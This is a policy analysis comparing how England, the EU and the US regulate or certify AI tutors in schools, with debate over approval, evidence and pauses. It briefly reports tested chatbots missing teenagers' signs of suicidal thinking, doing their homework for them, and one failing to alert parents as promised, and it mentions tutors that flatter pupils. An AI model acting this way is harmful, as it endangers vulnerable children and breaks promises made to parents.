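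The manipulation standard covers flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt, threats and peer pressure, such as telling a pupil that her classmates have already finished. A tutor that praised the answer 2/5 as brilliant would fail this standard. Minor rewards are acceptable if they serve a teaching purpose, like a badge for finishing a task. The department also rules out commercial tricks, including advertisements mixed into lessons, wording that steers users towards paid versions, and designs that prolong use to raise revenue. *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (Tes, 2026) reports that the education minister Paul Waugh raised concerns beyond chatbots, about platforms that use game-like features to increase screen time, and said the government was working on a code of practice.

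### Who checks the standards

Suppliers assess themselves against the English standards, and schools can check their claims only if they have the time and expertise. Teachmate (2026), a British company whose AI platform for teachers has over 380,000 users, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department develop the standards. Their involvement probably made the standards more practical, but schools that read the table are still relying on the company's own assessment.

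In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) welcomed the new standards but suspected that many tools in schools would not yet meet them, an informed guess not based on a count. Davies helped bring pupils' views into the process and works for Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI.

A product that falls short faces no penalty under the standards. No law stops a company from selling a tutor that gives away every answer, but some of the standards overlap with laws that do have penalties. The Information Commissioner, for example, can fine a company that misuses pupils' data, and the communications regulator Ofcom can act against some services that expose children to harmful content. Schools must also take into account the government's statutory guidance on keeping children safe, which refers them to the standards.

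The department also sets few thresholds that an assessor could apply. Filters should work "effectively and reliably", for instance, but it gives no acceptable failure rate. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 would produce a harmful reply without a filter, and the filter catches 99 percent of those replies:

harmful replies that reach pupils = 1,000,000 conversations × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10

Ten harmful replies in a million conversations might be acceptable if they were mild, but not if they encouraged self-harm. A certificate for AI tutors in England would need pass marks fixed in advance, as in the IDx-DR trial. Otherwise, each assessor would have to invent their own.

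### The proposed certificate

Ministers were at first reluctant to go beyond guidance. During a debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, the government rejected calls for clear standards for classroom technology and said only that it would "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, supported firmer rules.

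By October 2026, the government had decided to consult on a certification scheme for education technology. Kenney (2026) reported in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* that a government-funded pilot had found schools faced a "persistent challenge" in understanding which products would meet their needs. The plan also followed a report from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. According to Lucas, that report identified recurring compliance gaps in education technology. Concern about pupils' data therefore did more to prompt the scheme than doubts about whether pupils were learning.

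The consultation opened on 10 November 2026. The Department for Education gave it the title "Introducing an EdTech and AI product safety certification scheme", and it covers much more than chatbots. Press reports mention four kinds of product:

- AI tutoring tools
- platforms for pupils with special educational needs and disabilities
- management information systems, in which schools keep pupils' records
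- filtering tools, which block unsuitable websites and content

Certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements, which cover more than data protection and harmful content. Companies would also have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to the consultation, as quoted in Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Developmental harm could include making pupils less able to think for themselves. A harmless tutor could presumably be certified even if it taught pupils nothing.

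According to Lucas, ministers would make participation a legal requirement only if uptake was low, although Tes reported that products "will have to meet safety standards", which sounds compulsory. On Lucas's account, a company that did not apply could at first go on selling to schools. The makers of the worst products would have little reason to apply, so a voluntary certificate would protect pupils only if schools refused to buy products without one.

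The department would run the scheme in-house but, like the MHRA, it could set the rules, keep the register and leave most of the assessing to outside bodies. Whoever tests the products will need skills that few education officials have, such as probing language models and inspecting data systems.

### The government as promoter and examiner

In January 2026, the same department also announced plans to make AI tutoring tools available to schools by the end of 2027, which it said could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. It also put £23 million into expanding its testbeds, in which more than 1,000 schools and colleges will try out AI tools and assistive technology. In February it invited suppliers to an online briefing. According to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, their feedback would help it decide the tools' scope, how to deliver them and what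 commercial approach to take.

Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reported that the professional body for human tutors wanted the government to consult tutors before introducing AI tools, and feared that pupils would use the tools without enough human oversight. Tutors have an interest in limiting the software because it could take some of their work, but they also know a good deal about what struggling pupils need.

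The department's plans for AI tutoring include a pioneers programme and a national benchmark for AI tutors. A benchmark is a set of tasks for scoring different products in the same way. Assessors might give each tutor the same hundred wrong answers to fractions questions and grade its replies for accuracy and helpfulness. Such a benchmark would be closer to the FDA's proposed board exam than to a randomised trial. It could show that one tutor gives better hints than another, but not whether pupils who receive those hints know more a month later.

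The testbeds could help fill that gap if researchers use them to compare pupils who have a tutor with similar pupils who do not. The department needs better evidence, as *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* acknowledges that the industry has struggled to produce accessible, high-quality evidence of impact.

A department that promotes AI tutors, helps to develop them and certifies them has a conflict of interest. If a tutor from its own programme failed the safety assessment, ministers would have to admit that a flagship policy had gone wrong. In health, the British government reduces this problem by dividing the work between the MHRA, NICE and the health service. The department could similarly give the final decision on certificates to an independent panel.

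### Do certificates only check paperwork?

The EDDS Institute, which audits education technology, criticised existing certificates in written evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee. Between September and December 2025, it audited ten widely used platforms in the United Kingdom. The auditors read each company's documents, inspected the technology, watched a demonstration of the system, and compared the company's claims with what they observed.

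They found that companies usually had policies but often could not show that they followed them. Several could not produce basic evidence, such as a completed data protection impact assessment, security tests or working safeguarding controls. Rules for AI features were often underdeveloped or missing. Some platforms had good paperwork but lacked safeguards in practice, and others had sound technology but weak management. EDDS concluded that certification schemes and procurement frameworks rely too much on vendors' own documents, and that schools have no dependable way to tell safe products from unsafe ones. It contrasted this with medicine, architecture and aviation, where independent checks come before use.

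Ten platforms are a small sample, and EDDS kept the companies anonymous for legal and commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot check its findings against the products. The audits also did not measure learning. The institute also has an interest in the outcome. Its founder, Hillman, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, leads a team that audits education technology, and compulsory audits would presumably bring such teams more work. The findings may still be right, but they are better evidence that some widely used products have serious gaps than of how common those gaps are.

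The contrast with medicine is also less sharp than EDDS suggests, because FDA reviewers and notified bodies work largely from makers' documents too. But the law specifies what those documents must contain, inspectors can visit the factory, and a company that lies to the regulator risks prosecution, although PIP still deceived its notified body despite these safeguards.

A certificate for AI tutors could avoid part of this problem with simple, inexpensive tests. An assessor can log in as a ten-year-old, ask for the answer twenty times, mention feeling hopeless and see how the tutor responds. She can find out whether it flatters pupils or reveals solutions too soon without seeing the company's documents. But she can't tell from the screen where the company sends a child's data or whether it uses the child's essays to train a model. To check those, she would have to inspect the company's systems,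 as EDDS recommends.

The certification plan partly addresses the criticism, because schools would no longer each have to judge the same product alone. How fully it does so depends on whether assessors test the products or only read what suppliers send them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It lists four uses in education as high-risk:

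- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the results steer their learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- detecting cheating in tests

An AI tutor is most likely to fall under the use concerning evaluation. A chatbot that explains fractions on request and keeps no record of how the pupil does would probably not count as high-risk, but one that marks her answers, decides that she hasn't mastered common denominators and chooses her next unit probably would. A tutor could therefore become high-risk when its maker enables it to adapt lessons to each pupil, which is one of the main selling points of AI tutors.

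Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human decision. The maker must record why it thinks the exemption applies. However, a system that profiles people can never be exempt, so a tutor that builds up a record of each child's strengths and weaknesses is unlikely to qualify.

The maker of a high-risk tutor will have to manage risks throughout the product's life and consider whether it could harm people under 18. It must use suitable data, keep technical records, design the product so that people can oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. It must also register the product in an EU database and report serious incidents after release. Schools will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system. None of these duties requires the maker to show that pupils learn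 more. For a tutor, accuracy might mean correctly judging whether a pupil understands fractions, which is useful but does not show that the tutor taught her anything.

The maker of a high-risk tutor can carry out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality system and technical file against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An AI medical device in class IIa or above needs a notified body, which checks the AI requirements as part of its usual review.

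The EU's legislators treated medical devices and AI tutors differently for a practical reason. Notified bodies had assessed medical devices for decades, but hardly any outside assessors had experience of certifying software for schools. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment at first and gave the European Commission power to extend it later. As a result, a school will learn much less from a CE mark on an AI tutor than a hospital will from the same mark on an infusion pump.

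The duties have also been delayed from their original start date of 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act's transitional rules, a tutor already on sale by the starting date is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. Companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can order a product off the market.

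Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI that infers pupils' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. English suppliers, however, should look for signs of distress. A tutor that detects worrying words in typed messages could comply with both sets of rules, but one that detects sadness in a child's voice would have to rely on the safety exception in the EU.

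### Evidence tiers in the United States

American federal law comes closer than the English or European rules to asking whether a product teaches. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on school funding, sorts evidence for educational programmes into four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong | At least one well-run randomised trial with a positive result |
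| 2. Moderate | At least one well-run study that compares similar groups without random assignment |
| 3. Promising | At least one well-run correlational study that adjusts for differences between pupils |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | A good reason, from earlier research, to expect a benefit, plus continuing efforts to study the effects |

For the top three tiers, the study must find a statistically significant improvement in pupils' results or another relevant outcome. Districts that receive federal money to improve struggling schools must spend it on programmes in those tiers. Many other federal funds can also be spent on programmes in the fourth tier. A new AI tutor with no completed study of its own could probably qualify for that tier on the basis of research on human tutoring, as long as an evaluation had started.

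The law behind the tiers restricts how districts may spend certain money but, unlike device clearance, doesn't restrict companies from selling tutors. A district can use local money to buy a tutor that has no evidence behind it. States and districts judge the evidence, often with help from the federal What Works Clearinghouse or from Evidence for ESSA, a website run by Johns Hopkins University.

The tiers also measure how trustworthy a result is, rather than how large. Suppose a company randomly assigns 40,000 pupils, half of them to its tutor. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the groups would typically vary by chance, is roughly:

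standard error = √(1/20,000 + 1/20,000) = 0.01 SD

With a standard error of 0.01 SD, a gain of 0.02 SD would just count as statistically significant. The tutor could then qualify for the top tier, even though the gain would move the average pupil only from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. A small trial might fail to detect a much larger benefit. A school therefore needs to know the size of the effect as well as the tier. It also needs to know whether the company tested the version now on sale.

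The tiers don't cover safety. A tutor could be backed by an excellent trial and still respond badly to a child who mentions self-harm, and its vendor could still sell her data. Districts have to check for these risks separately.

### American certificates and buying rules

Non-profit organisations have tried to make the separate checks easier. Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, introduced a certificate called Responsibly Designed AI in *A new certification to empower informed AI product procurement* (2025). It developed the requirements with 39 district leaders, school staff, technologists and AI researchers. The certificate is meant to identify products whose makers have taken appropriate steps to reduce risks and serve all pupils fairly and securely, so that districts don't have to rely on marketing. It is voluntary and does not show that a product improves learning.

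In 2024, Digital Promise, Mote's organisation InnovateEDU and several other groups agreed on five qualities schools should look for in any education technology. It should be safe, evidence-based, inclusive, usable and interoperable, meaning it works with a school's other systems. Unlike most of the formal schemes, this list covers both safety and learning. It gives districts a common vocabulary, but they decide whether to require any of the five qualities.

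Other proposals would put more pressure on vendors. The Federation of American Scientists wants guardrails on how districts buy AI, and the conservative think tank American Compass has proposed certification. Buying rules can change what vendors do without a new regulator. If a large state refused to sign contracts for uncertified tutors, most companies would apply for certification because they could not afford to lose the sales. But small districts would still depend on how well the assessor evaluated the tutors.

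Of the school schemes compared here, only the top three American tiers require a measured effect, usually on pupils' results, and those tiers do not cover safety. Medical device regulators consider safety and effectiveness together, although the evidence of effectiveness is often limited.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Is it compulsory? | If a product falls short | Proof of learning or benefit |
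|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English product safety standards | Safety, privacy and behaviour towards pupils | The supplier, and schools if they choose | No | No direct penalty | Evidence for the supplier's claims, with no set type of study |
| Proposed English certificate | Safety, including emotional and developmental harm | A scheme run by the Department for Education | Not at first | No certificate, but sales can continue | None |
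| EU AI Act, for high-risk tutors | Risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight | The maker | Yes, from December 2027 for new products | Fines or removal from the market | None |
| US evidence tiers | Effects on pupils | States and districts, using published studies | Only for some federal money | Districts cannot spend that money on it | A positive study for tiers 1 to 3 |
| Responsibly Designed AI certificate | Risks, fairness and security | A non-profit organisation | No | No certificate, but sales can continue | None |
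| US device review, for most class II and all class III devices | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | The FDA | Yes | The maker cannot sell it | Often a comparison with an older device; usually clinical trials for class III |
| EU device review, above the lowest class | Safety, performance and clinical benefit | A notified body | Yes | The maker cannot sell it | A clinical evaluation, sometimes from studies of equivalent devices |

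## Three views on whether AI tutors should need approval

Almost nobody defends the way schools choose AI tutors now. Some critics want a public body to approve each product before schools can buy it. Others would let schools use promising products and gather evidence as they go, because a product may have changed by the time a long study ends. A third group wants schools to stop using AI tutors, or not to start, until somebody has shown that they help. A few people hold more than one of these views. In *An FDA for EdTech and Other Policy Reforms*, Adam Sparks asks for a government body to check products but also explains why studies of software go out of date so quickly. His small company, Short Answer, sells a writing tool to schools.

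### Approval before sale

The main American proposal comes from American Compass' policy brief *Setting Real Standards for AI in Schools*. Companies would have to meet federal rules on safety, transparency and teaching before offering AI products to "school districts using federal funds". The administration would set up a certification programme, and Congress would then write the requirements into law. American Compass presents this as careful spending of public money rather than heavy-handed regulation.

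The plan's reach would depend on how Congress worded the condition about federal funds. Nearly every American school district takes some federal money, so if accepting it meant buying only certified AI products, certification would work almost like a licence. If the rule covered only purchases made with federal money, it would have the same gap as the federal evidence tiers.

American Compass draws mainly on schools' experience with laptops and tablets. In a 2025 white paper for the group, Brad Littlejohn describes how schools first taught computing as a subject and then began using computers to teach everything else, without research showing that this helped. American schools had 4.5 million iPads by 2013. Over the next eleven years, the share of eighth-graders (aged 13 to 14) who read below the basic level rose from 22 to 33 percent.

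Littlejohn accepts that these trends do not prove that the devices caused the decline. For support, he cites other research, including a review of 126 studies by the research centre J-PAL, which found that giving pupils more access to computers did not raise their results. But he also quotes the review's finding of "enormous promise" in software that lets pupils build particular skills at their own pace, especially in mathematics. A fractions tutor is more like that software than like a free laptop, so the history supports checking each product more than it supports distrusting them all.

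American Compass also argues against leaving the choice to the market, because companies succeed by catering to their customers' existing preferences and habits, whereas educators are supposed to change those of their pupils. The ten-year-old who typed 2/5 might well prefer a tutor that gave her the answer, and a company that depends on high usage would have a reason to offer one.

*What medicine can teach us about regulating AI in education*, written soon after the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, proposed two separate checks for England. Its author, Alex Scharaschkin, directs research at the exam board AQA. A general AI regulator would check safety, like the MHRA in medicine, and the Department for Education would then check educational effectiveness, in a role like that of NICE. The department could award a quality mark to products backed by good research, with help from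 exam boards such as AQA and from the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools. The certificate that ministers have since proposed would cover safety but not effectiveness.

Scharaschkin compares AI tools to the actors in *Casualty*, a BBC hospital drama, who sound like doctors but could not operate on anybody. A language model can likewise sound like a good teacher, so a head teacher who watches a demonstration may learn little about whether it can teach. He also likes the leaflet in a packet of medicine, which lists the risks and helps people decide whether to take the medicine. A similar leaflet for an AI tutor might warn that its maker had never tried it with pupils still learning English.

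His model is drug regulation, which is stricter than the regulation of most devices. A new drug usually goes through years of trials in patients, while most AI devices do not. People who want AI tutors regulated "like medicine" may therefore be asking for far more evidence than the FDA requires for a typical AI device.

In September 2026, Shauna Knox made a narrower demand in The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, calling for a test for bias before a district signs any contract. A basic version could be quick. An assessor might send a tutor the same wrong answer in standard English, a regional dialect and the English of a recent immigrant, and compare the hints. Burch and colleagues found that many large districts have no such check.

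Requiring approval could also lead companies to learn more about their own products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which covers AI in general rather than in schools, takes this argument from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski. She writes that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. A company that cannot sell a drug without evidence will pay for the trials. Fines have less effect because a rich technology company can budget for them. The institute also found that the FDA's power over a company drops sharply once its product is on sale.

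Sparks has experienced the lack of such a requirement himself. At a conference, the company in the next booth told teachers that its product had improved writing scores by 20 percent. Sparks looked for the evidence and found only one teacher, whose pupils' state test scores had risen by 20 percent from one year to the next. The two years' scores came from different pupils, and nobody had compared either group with pupils who did not use the product. Sparks admits that he was tempted to produce something similar. His own product had a basis in research and good survey results but no proof yet that it raised scores, and he feared that saying so would lose him customers. Several organisations already publish lists of recommended products, but no district has ever asked him about such a list.

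However, approval produces only the evidence that the regulator requires. The FDA requires trials for new drugs but seldom for AI devices, few of which have had a randomised trial. Sparks would require every product to reach at least the fourth and weakest federal evidence tier, which his rival at the conference could probably have done. Regulators would have to require measurements of learning to get the effect that Kapczynski describes.

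The AI Now Institute agrees that safety and efficacy should be assessed together, since nobody can decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. It also distinguishes the "users" who buy an AI system from the "subjects" on whom they use it. A school district is the user of an AI tutor and the pupils are its subjects, so the district's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the tutor is good for the pupils.

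The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It acknowledges that the FDA's requirements reduce competition, that staff move back and forth between the FDA and the industry, and that companies' fees pay for the FDA's reviews. In schools, the cost of approval would fall hardest on small firms. Google could afford a large trial, but a company the size of Short Answer might have to close or sell itself to a bigger one.

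### Evidence from use

Sparks could run a large randomised trial of his writing tool and find that it works. But he says the trial would take a year or more, and in that time his company might add 15 features and completely change the product. The result would then apply to a version that schools could no longer buy.

In *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Alicea and McCormick (2026) object to an "RCT or nothing" mindset, in which people find no randomised controlled trial and stop looking for evidence of any kind. Alicea runs a research partnership on teachers' professional learning, and McCormick works for a foundation that funds education projects. They report that only one in five education products in classrooms has any evidence that it can improve teaching or learning.

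They want evidence in stages. For the fractions tutor, the developer would start in a few classrooms and check that pupils could use the product and follow its hints. It would then run A/B tests, in which the software randomly gives some pupils one version of a feature and the rest another. Half the pupils who typed 2/5 might get a drawing and the other half a leading question, and researchers would see which group was better at 1/4 + 2/3 without help. They would also check whether the tutor changed pupils' behaviour as intended, for example by getting them to explain their reasoning more often. A large trial would come only when the design was stable, schools were using it consistently and the early results were good.

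This has practical advantages. Researchers studying a conventional teaching programme have to sit in classrooms and code what they see by hand, whereas an AI tool records its own use as it happens. If a feature fails, the developer can find out why and fix it before paying for a trial. Alicea and McCormick mention research centres that already develop and pilot generative AI products before formally testing them, with funding from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education.

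Their most detailed example of an AI tool, though, is a coach for teachers. The organisation Teaching Lab is comparing two versions of it, one of which puts more emphasis on student-centred instruction. Teachers can ignore the coach's bad advice, but children are less able to notice that a tutor is teaching them badly, so early experiments on them need closer supervision.

A/B tests also compare one version of a product with another, so they can show that drawings work better than questions without showing that either works better than an ordinary lesson. A company could improve its tutor every week and it could still be less useful than a worksheet. Partly for this reason, Alicea and McCormick keep the large trial at the end, but their plan doesn't require companies to run one. If a tutor is already selling well, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might go badly, and if the design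 keeps changing, the company can always say it is too early for a trial.

Outcomes-based contracts would give companies a financial reason to find out whether their products work. In Sparks's example, a school pays 60 percent of the price regardless and the rest only if pupils improve by an agreed amount, such as 15 percent on the state writing test. The school might also have to give every teacher an hour's training and have pupils use the product three times a week, and it would owe the full price if it didn't. Sparks cites early results in which schools with these contracts implemented products ten times better than the national average. That would be valuable if it held up, since so many pupils never open the software their schools have bought.

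Working out whether a company has earned the last 40 percent is difficult. Suppose that a school randomly gives the tutor to 100 of its 200 pupils and agrees to pay the rest if they score at least 0.1 SD higher than the others. The standard error is:

standard error = √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14 SD

A tutor with no effect would reach the target by luck about 24 percent of the time. A tutor that truly added 0.2 SD, a good result, would miss it just as often. Large districts could reduce these errors by pooling their pupils, but few contracts are likely to include a random comparison group. Without one, the school would also have to separate the tutor's effect from that of a new teacher or an easier test.

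Sparks has changed his mind about these contracts more than once. He told the education website Edutopia that they were a bad idea, but he now thinks they deserve more experiments. He notes that many districts struggle to manage ordinary purchase orders and that his own team is too small to handle such contracts at scale. A reader who works in a school system replied that the biggest companies would be best at making their results look good.

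Children also lose out when schools keep useful products from them. Jaime Casap makes this argument most forcefully in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* He spent 15 years at Google promoting classroom technology but thinks most of it has not earned schools' trust. He wants schools to judge products by the evidence for them instead of rejecting everything with "AI" in its description.

His example is a reading test in New Mexico, where fourth-graders have the lowest reading scores in the country. Software from Amira Learning listens to five- and six-year-olds reading aloud and detects hesitations and mistakes that a busy teacher could miss. Last school year, it flagged 16.7 percent of first-graders as showing signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The state's previous computer test had flagged as many as 45 percent, often because English was not a child's first language.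 With fewer false alarms, more specialist help can go to the children who need it. But parents objected over privacy and AI in general. Los Alamos and Santa Fe paused the software, and districts across the state can now opt out.

Casap's figures do not show that the new test finds the right children. A computer that flagged 16.7 percent of pupils at random would match the national estimates equally well. To learn whether the test finds the right children, researchers would need to compare the software's results with specialists' diagnoses, as Abràmoff and colleagues did for IDx-DR. Casap also likens the parents' resistance to refusing the measles vaccine, but the "settled science" he describes is about teaching reading through phonics, and Amira still has to show that its software applies that science well.

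Amira's product is also a screening test rather than an AI tutor, and Casap acknowledges that the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles do not target it. But his point about delay does apply to tutors. If a regulator holds back a good one for three years, a struggling nine-year-old will be twelve before she can use it. This harm is harder to trace than the harm from a bad product, because nobody can identify the children who would have learned fractions from a product their school never bought.

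### A pause first

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced restrictions on generative AI within days of each other in early September 2026. New York's one-year moratorium on generative AI that pupils use themselves covers about 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. High schools are exempt but must teach two 45-minute lessons a year about AI. Los Angeles removed generative AI from the district devices of pupils of all ages. Both policies cover AI tutors that run on language models.

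Parents had pressed for the New York moratorium. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, became alarmed when her son told her his class was replacing physical books with AI reading assessments. She joined other parents in 2025 to demand a halt. California teachers have gone further by calling for a statewide pause, and the petition *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools* asks education leaders and lawmakers for a much longer pause than New York's.

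Technology companies have responded with contractual promises. A week after the Los Angeles announcement, Microsoft accepted ten standards that the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, had drawn up for districts to add to their contracts. The standards bar Microsoft from training AI models on pupils' data or supplying chatbots that foster emotional attachment, and require it to report data breaches within 72 hours. If Microsoft breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages. Anthropic has since adopted the standards too. Clancy called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they did not address her worries about pupils' learning and well-being. They give districts more protection than a marketing promise, but only if districts adopt them. About two dozen had expressed interest by December.

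A district that wants to switch off AI may also need its suppliers' cooperation. Keierleber reports that Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and that 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

A time limit on a pause does not tell a company what it would have to prove. The *Open Letter* against "AI-mediated tutoring" in England's schools is more specific. It is addressed to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the education secretary, Lucy Powell, and Hiemstra (2026) shared it on the social network Mastodon on 28 September. Its signatories want the government to pause the planned national rollout and make six commitments in all:

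- stop the rollout and spend public money on proven help, such as teacher-led and small-group tutoring
- show that the benefits of AI tutoring justify its risks and its cost
- compare it with teaching by people, and measure retention, independent thinking and relationships as well as scores
- assess safety, educational value and effects on development separately
- publish every trial's plan and results, including disappointing ones, and set conditions for withdrawing the product
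- protect disadvantaged children from bearing most of the risk

The signatories worry mainly that pupils may do better work with an AI tutor but learn less. They cite a trial in which pupils who had practised with ChatGPT did 17 percent worse than others once they lost access to it. They think the real test is what a child can do "when the AI is gone", and they point out that a safety certificate would not show this.

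The signatories also dispute the government's argument from fairness. In the UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, ministers point out that only one in four disadvantaged pupils gets at least a grade 5 in English and mathematics at GCSE, the exams that pupils in England take at 16, compared with more than half of other pupils. Ministers want AI tutors to help children whose families cannot pay for private lessons. The signatories reply that children with the fewest alternatives should not be the first to receive an uncertain technology, and that inequality is a reason to require a higher standard of evidence.

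Who is right depends partly on what these children would get otherwise. If the government would pay for human tutors instead, an AI tutor should have to do at least as well for the money. If a child would get no extra help, even a mediocre AI tutor might be an improvement, provided it did not weaken her ability to work alone. The signatories want money to go to human help, but pausing the rollout would not guarantee that. They also overstate their case in places, calling the evidence "highly contested" in one paragraph and "mostly negative" in another.

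The letter's demands would still allow trials, which makes them closer to premarket approval than they first appear. A drug company may give an unapproved drug to volunteers in a trial but may not sell it to the public. Researchers could likewise test an AI tutor in some schools while the national rollout was on hold.

Ben Williamson, an academic who studies education technology, is also uneasy about the trials. He has analysed three years of English policy on AI tutors. According to Downes (2026), he describes a sequence that starts with prototypes, moves to pilots in schools and is supposed to end with one standard model of AI tutoring used nationwide. Dawson College's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, another summary of his argument, calls the pilot schools "living laboratories". Six funded companies or partnerships are involved, including Pearson with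 Anthropic and Google with Eedi. Williamson objects that this process leaves out wider public debate. By the time the results come in, officials are likely to be discussing how to expand AI tutoring rather than whether schools should have it.

The government has a reasonable answer to part of this. The UK government's *AI in education* says that its testbeds, launched in May 2025, are meant to produce evidence on pupils' results, teachers' workload and inclusion. Critics who demand evidence have little reason to object to collecting it. Schools Week's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reports that teachers will also help to write sample classroom interactions and scoring criteria for the national benchmarks. But this gives teachers a say in how an AI tutor should behave, which is not the choice Williamson wants the public to have.

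In *Written evidence*, submitted to Parliament, Fabio Tollon and Michał Wieczorek make almost the opposite complaint, that AI tutors get too little testing. They argue that schools usually pilot and evaluate a new curriculum or staffing change before adopting it widely, whereas AI tutors spread on the strength of commercial claims and general enthusiasm. They are particularly concerned that no long-term study has tracked how AI tutoring affects children's emotional and intellectual development. Harm to a child's sense of self or capacity for relationships could be hard to reverse.

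Other critics doubt that trials measure the right things. In *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, Leaton Gray (2026) argues that England has spent 15 years building a formidable system for testing whether educational programmes work, and may have become very good at answering the wrong questions. In her view, better evidence about a programme is not the same as overcoming disadvantage. The National Education Union, in *AI in schools and colleges*, makes a related objection to the department's specification for AI tutors, which includes a chatbot, a generator of practice questions and a system for tracking progress. Drawing on academic work, the union argues that such products reduce children to data about their performance. A trial that measured only test scores would miss this kind of harm. Researchers could also measure whether pupils turned to classmates and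 teachers less often, but somebody would still have to decide how to weigh that loss against any gain in marks.

A practical difficulty for any pause is that pupils have phones. Yvette Renteria, in *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, cites a nationally representative American survey by Common Sense Media, the children's media organisation where she is chief program officer. Of the teenagers surveyed, 44 percent said that their school had banned an AI tool, and 59 percent of those had used it anyway on a personal device. That is about 26 percent of all teenagers in the survey:

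0.44 × 0.59 = 0.26

A school ban therefore moves some use to places where no teacher can see it. Renteria's colleagues have tested leading chatbots with simulated teenage users. The chatbots missed signs of suicidal thinking and completed whatever homework they were given. Despite a promise that ChatGPT for Teens would alert parents to dangerous conversations, it did not do so when the testers simulated a crisis.

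The survey does not show that bans fail. A teenager who used a chatbot every day before a ban and once afterwards would still count among the 59 percent. Common Sense Media also ran the survey before the New York and Los Angeles restrictions, and New York's moratorium mostly covers younger children, who are less likely to have their own phones. The survey does suggest that it matters which tools a school blocks. If a school removes a tutor that would have given the girl a hint about her fractions, she may ask a chatbot at home and get the answer, 5/6, straight away.

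Renteria compares bans to abstinence-only sex education, but she supports a pause to give schools more time, as long as they use it to teach children how AI works and when not to trust it. Her team has not yet found a tool that is valuable for children and their learning, according to EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026). Schools that follow her advice will have to decide what evidence would persuade them to end the pause.

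### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether early tests predict learning. An approval body needs something it can measure before sale, such as a benchmark score or pupils' progress over a few weeks. If good results usually mean that pupils know more a year later, approval could be fairly quick. The *Open Letter* gives reasons to think that these early results can be misleading. Alicea and McCormick's early stages have the same weakness, because developers would choose between designs using quick results.

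How long proof takes affects all three positions. If one school term were enough, a company could finish a trial before its product changed much, and a one-year pause would be long enough to learn something. If it takes three years, Sparks's objection becomes much stronger, and a pause until then would cover a large part of a child's time at school.

Supporters of gathering evidence while AI tutors are in use must also assume that somebody would notice if a tutor did harm. A parent can show the school a record of a frightening reply. But when a pupil gradually loses the ability to work without help, there is no such record, and a teacher may blame the pupil or a hard year. If schools can't detect slow harm, the case for strict checks before release is stronger.

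People also disagree about what adults owe to children who did not choose the product. Casap is concerned first with children who go without useful help, while Tollon and Wieczorek are concerned with children whose development suffers in ways that are hard to undo. Better evidence would show how many children are in each group, but people could still disagree about how much risk a school may take with one child for the sake of another.

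Finally, approval is worth little if it applies only to a version that pupils no longer use. A company can change the underlying model or its instructions overnight, and a tutor that used to offer hints might start giving out answers. Reviewing every change would be slow and expensive, so supporters of approval need a way to tell which changes matter.

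## What tests and trials of AI tutors have shown

The maker of an AI tutor could offer a regulator evidence from laboratory tests, trials with pupils, or both. In a laboratory test, researchers send prepared messages to the software and score its replies. In a trial, pupils use the tutor and then take a test. Laboratory tests are quick and cheap enough to repeat for every new version, but they can't show that pupils learned anything. The results of several large trials range from a clear gain to a loss.

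### A laboratory test for bad teaching

Most safety tests of language models check for toxic or dangerous content. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) instead tests for replies that are polite and correct but leave the pupil with nothing to work out. In one example, a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A good tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation to check, while a bad one would say that x is 5 and write out every step.

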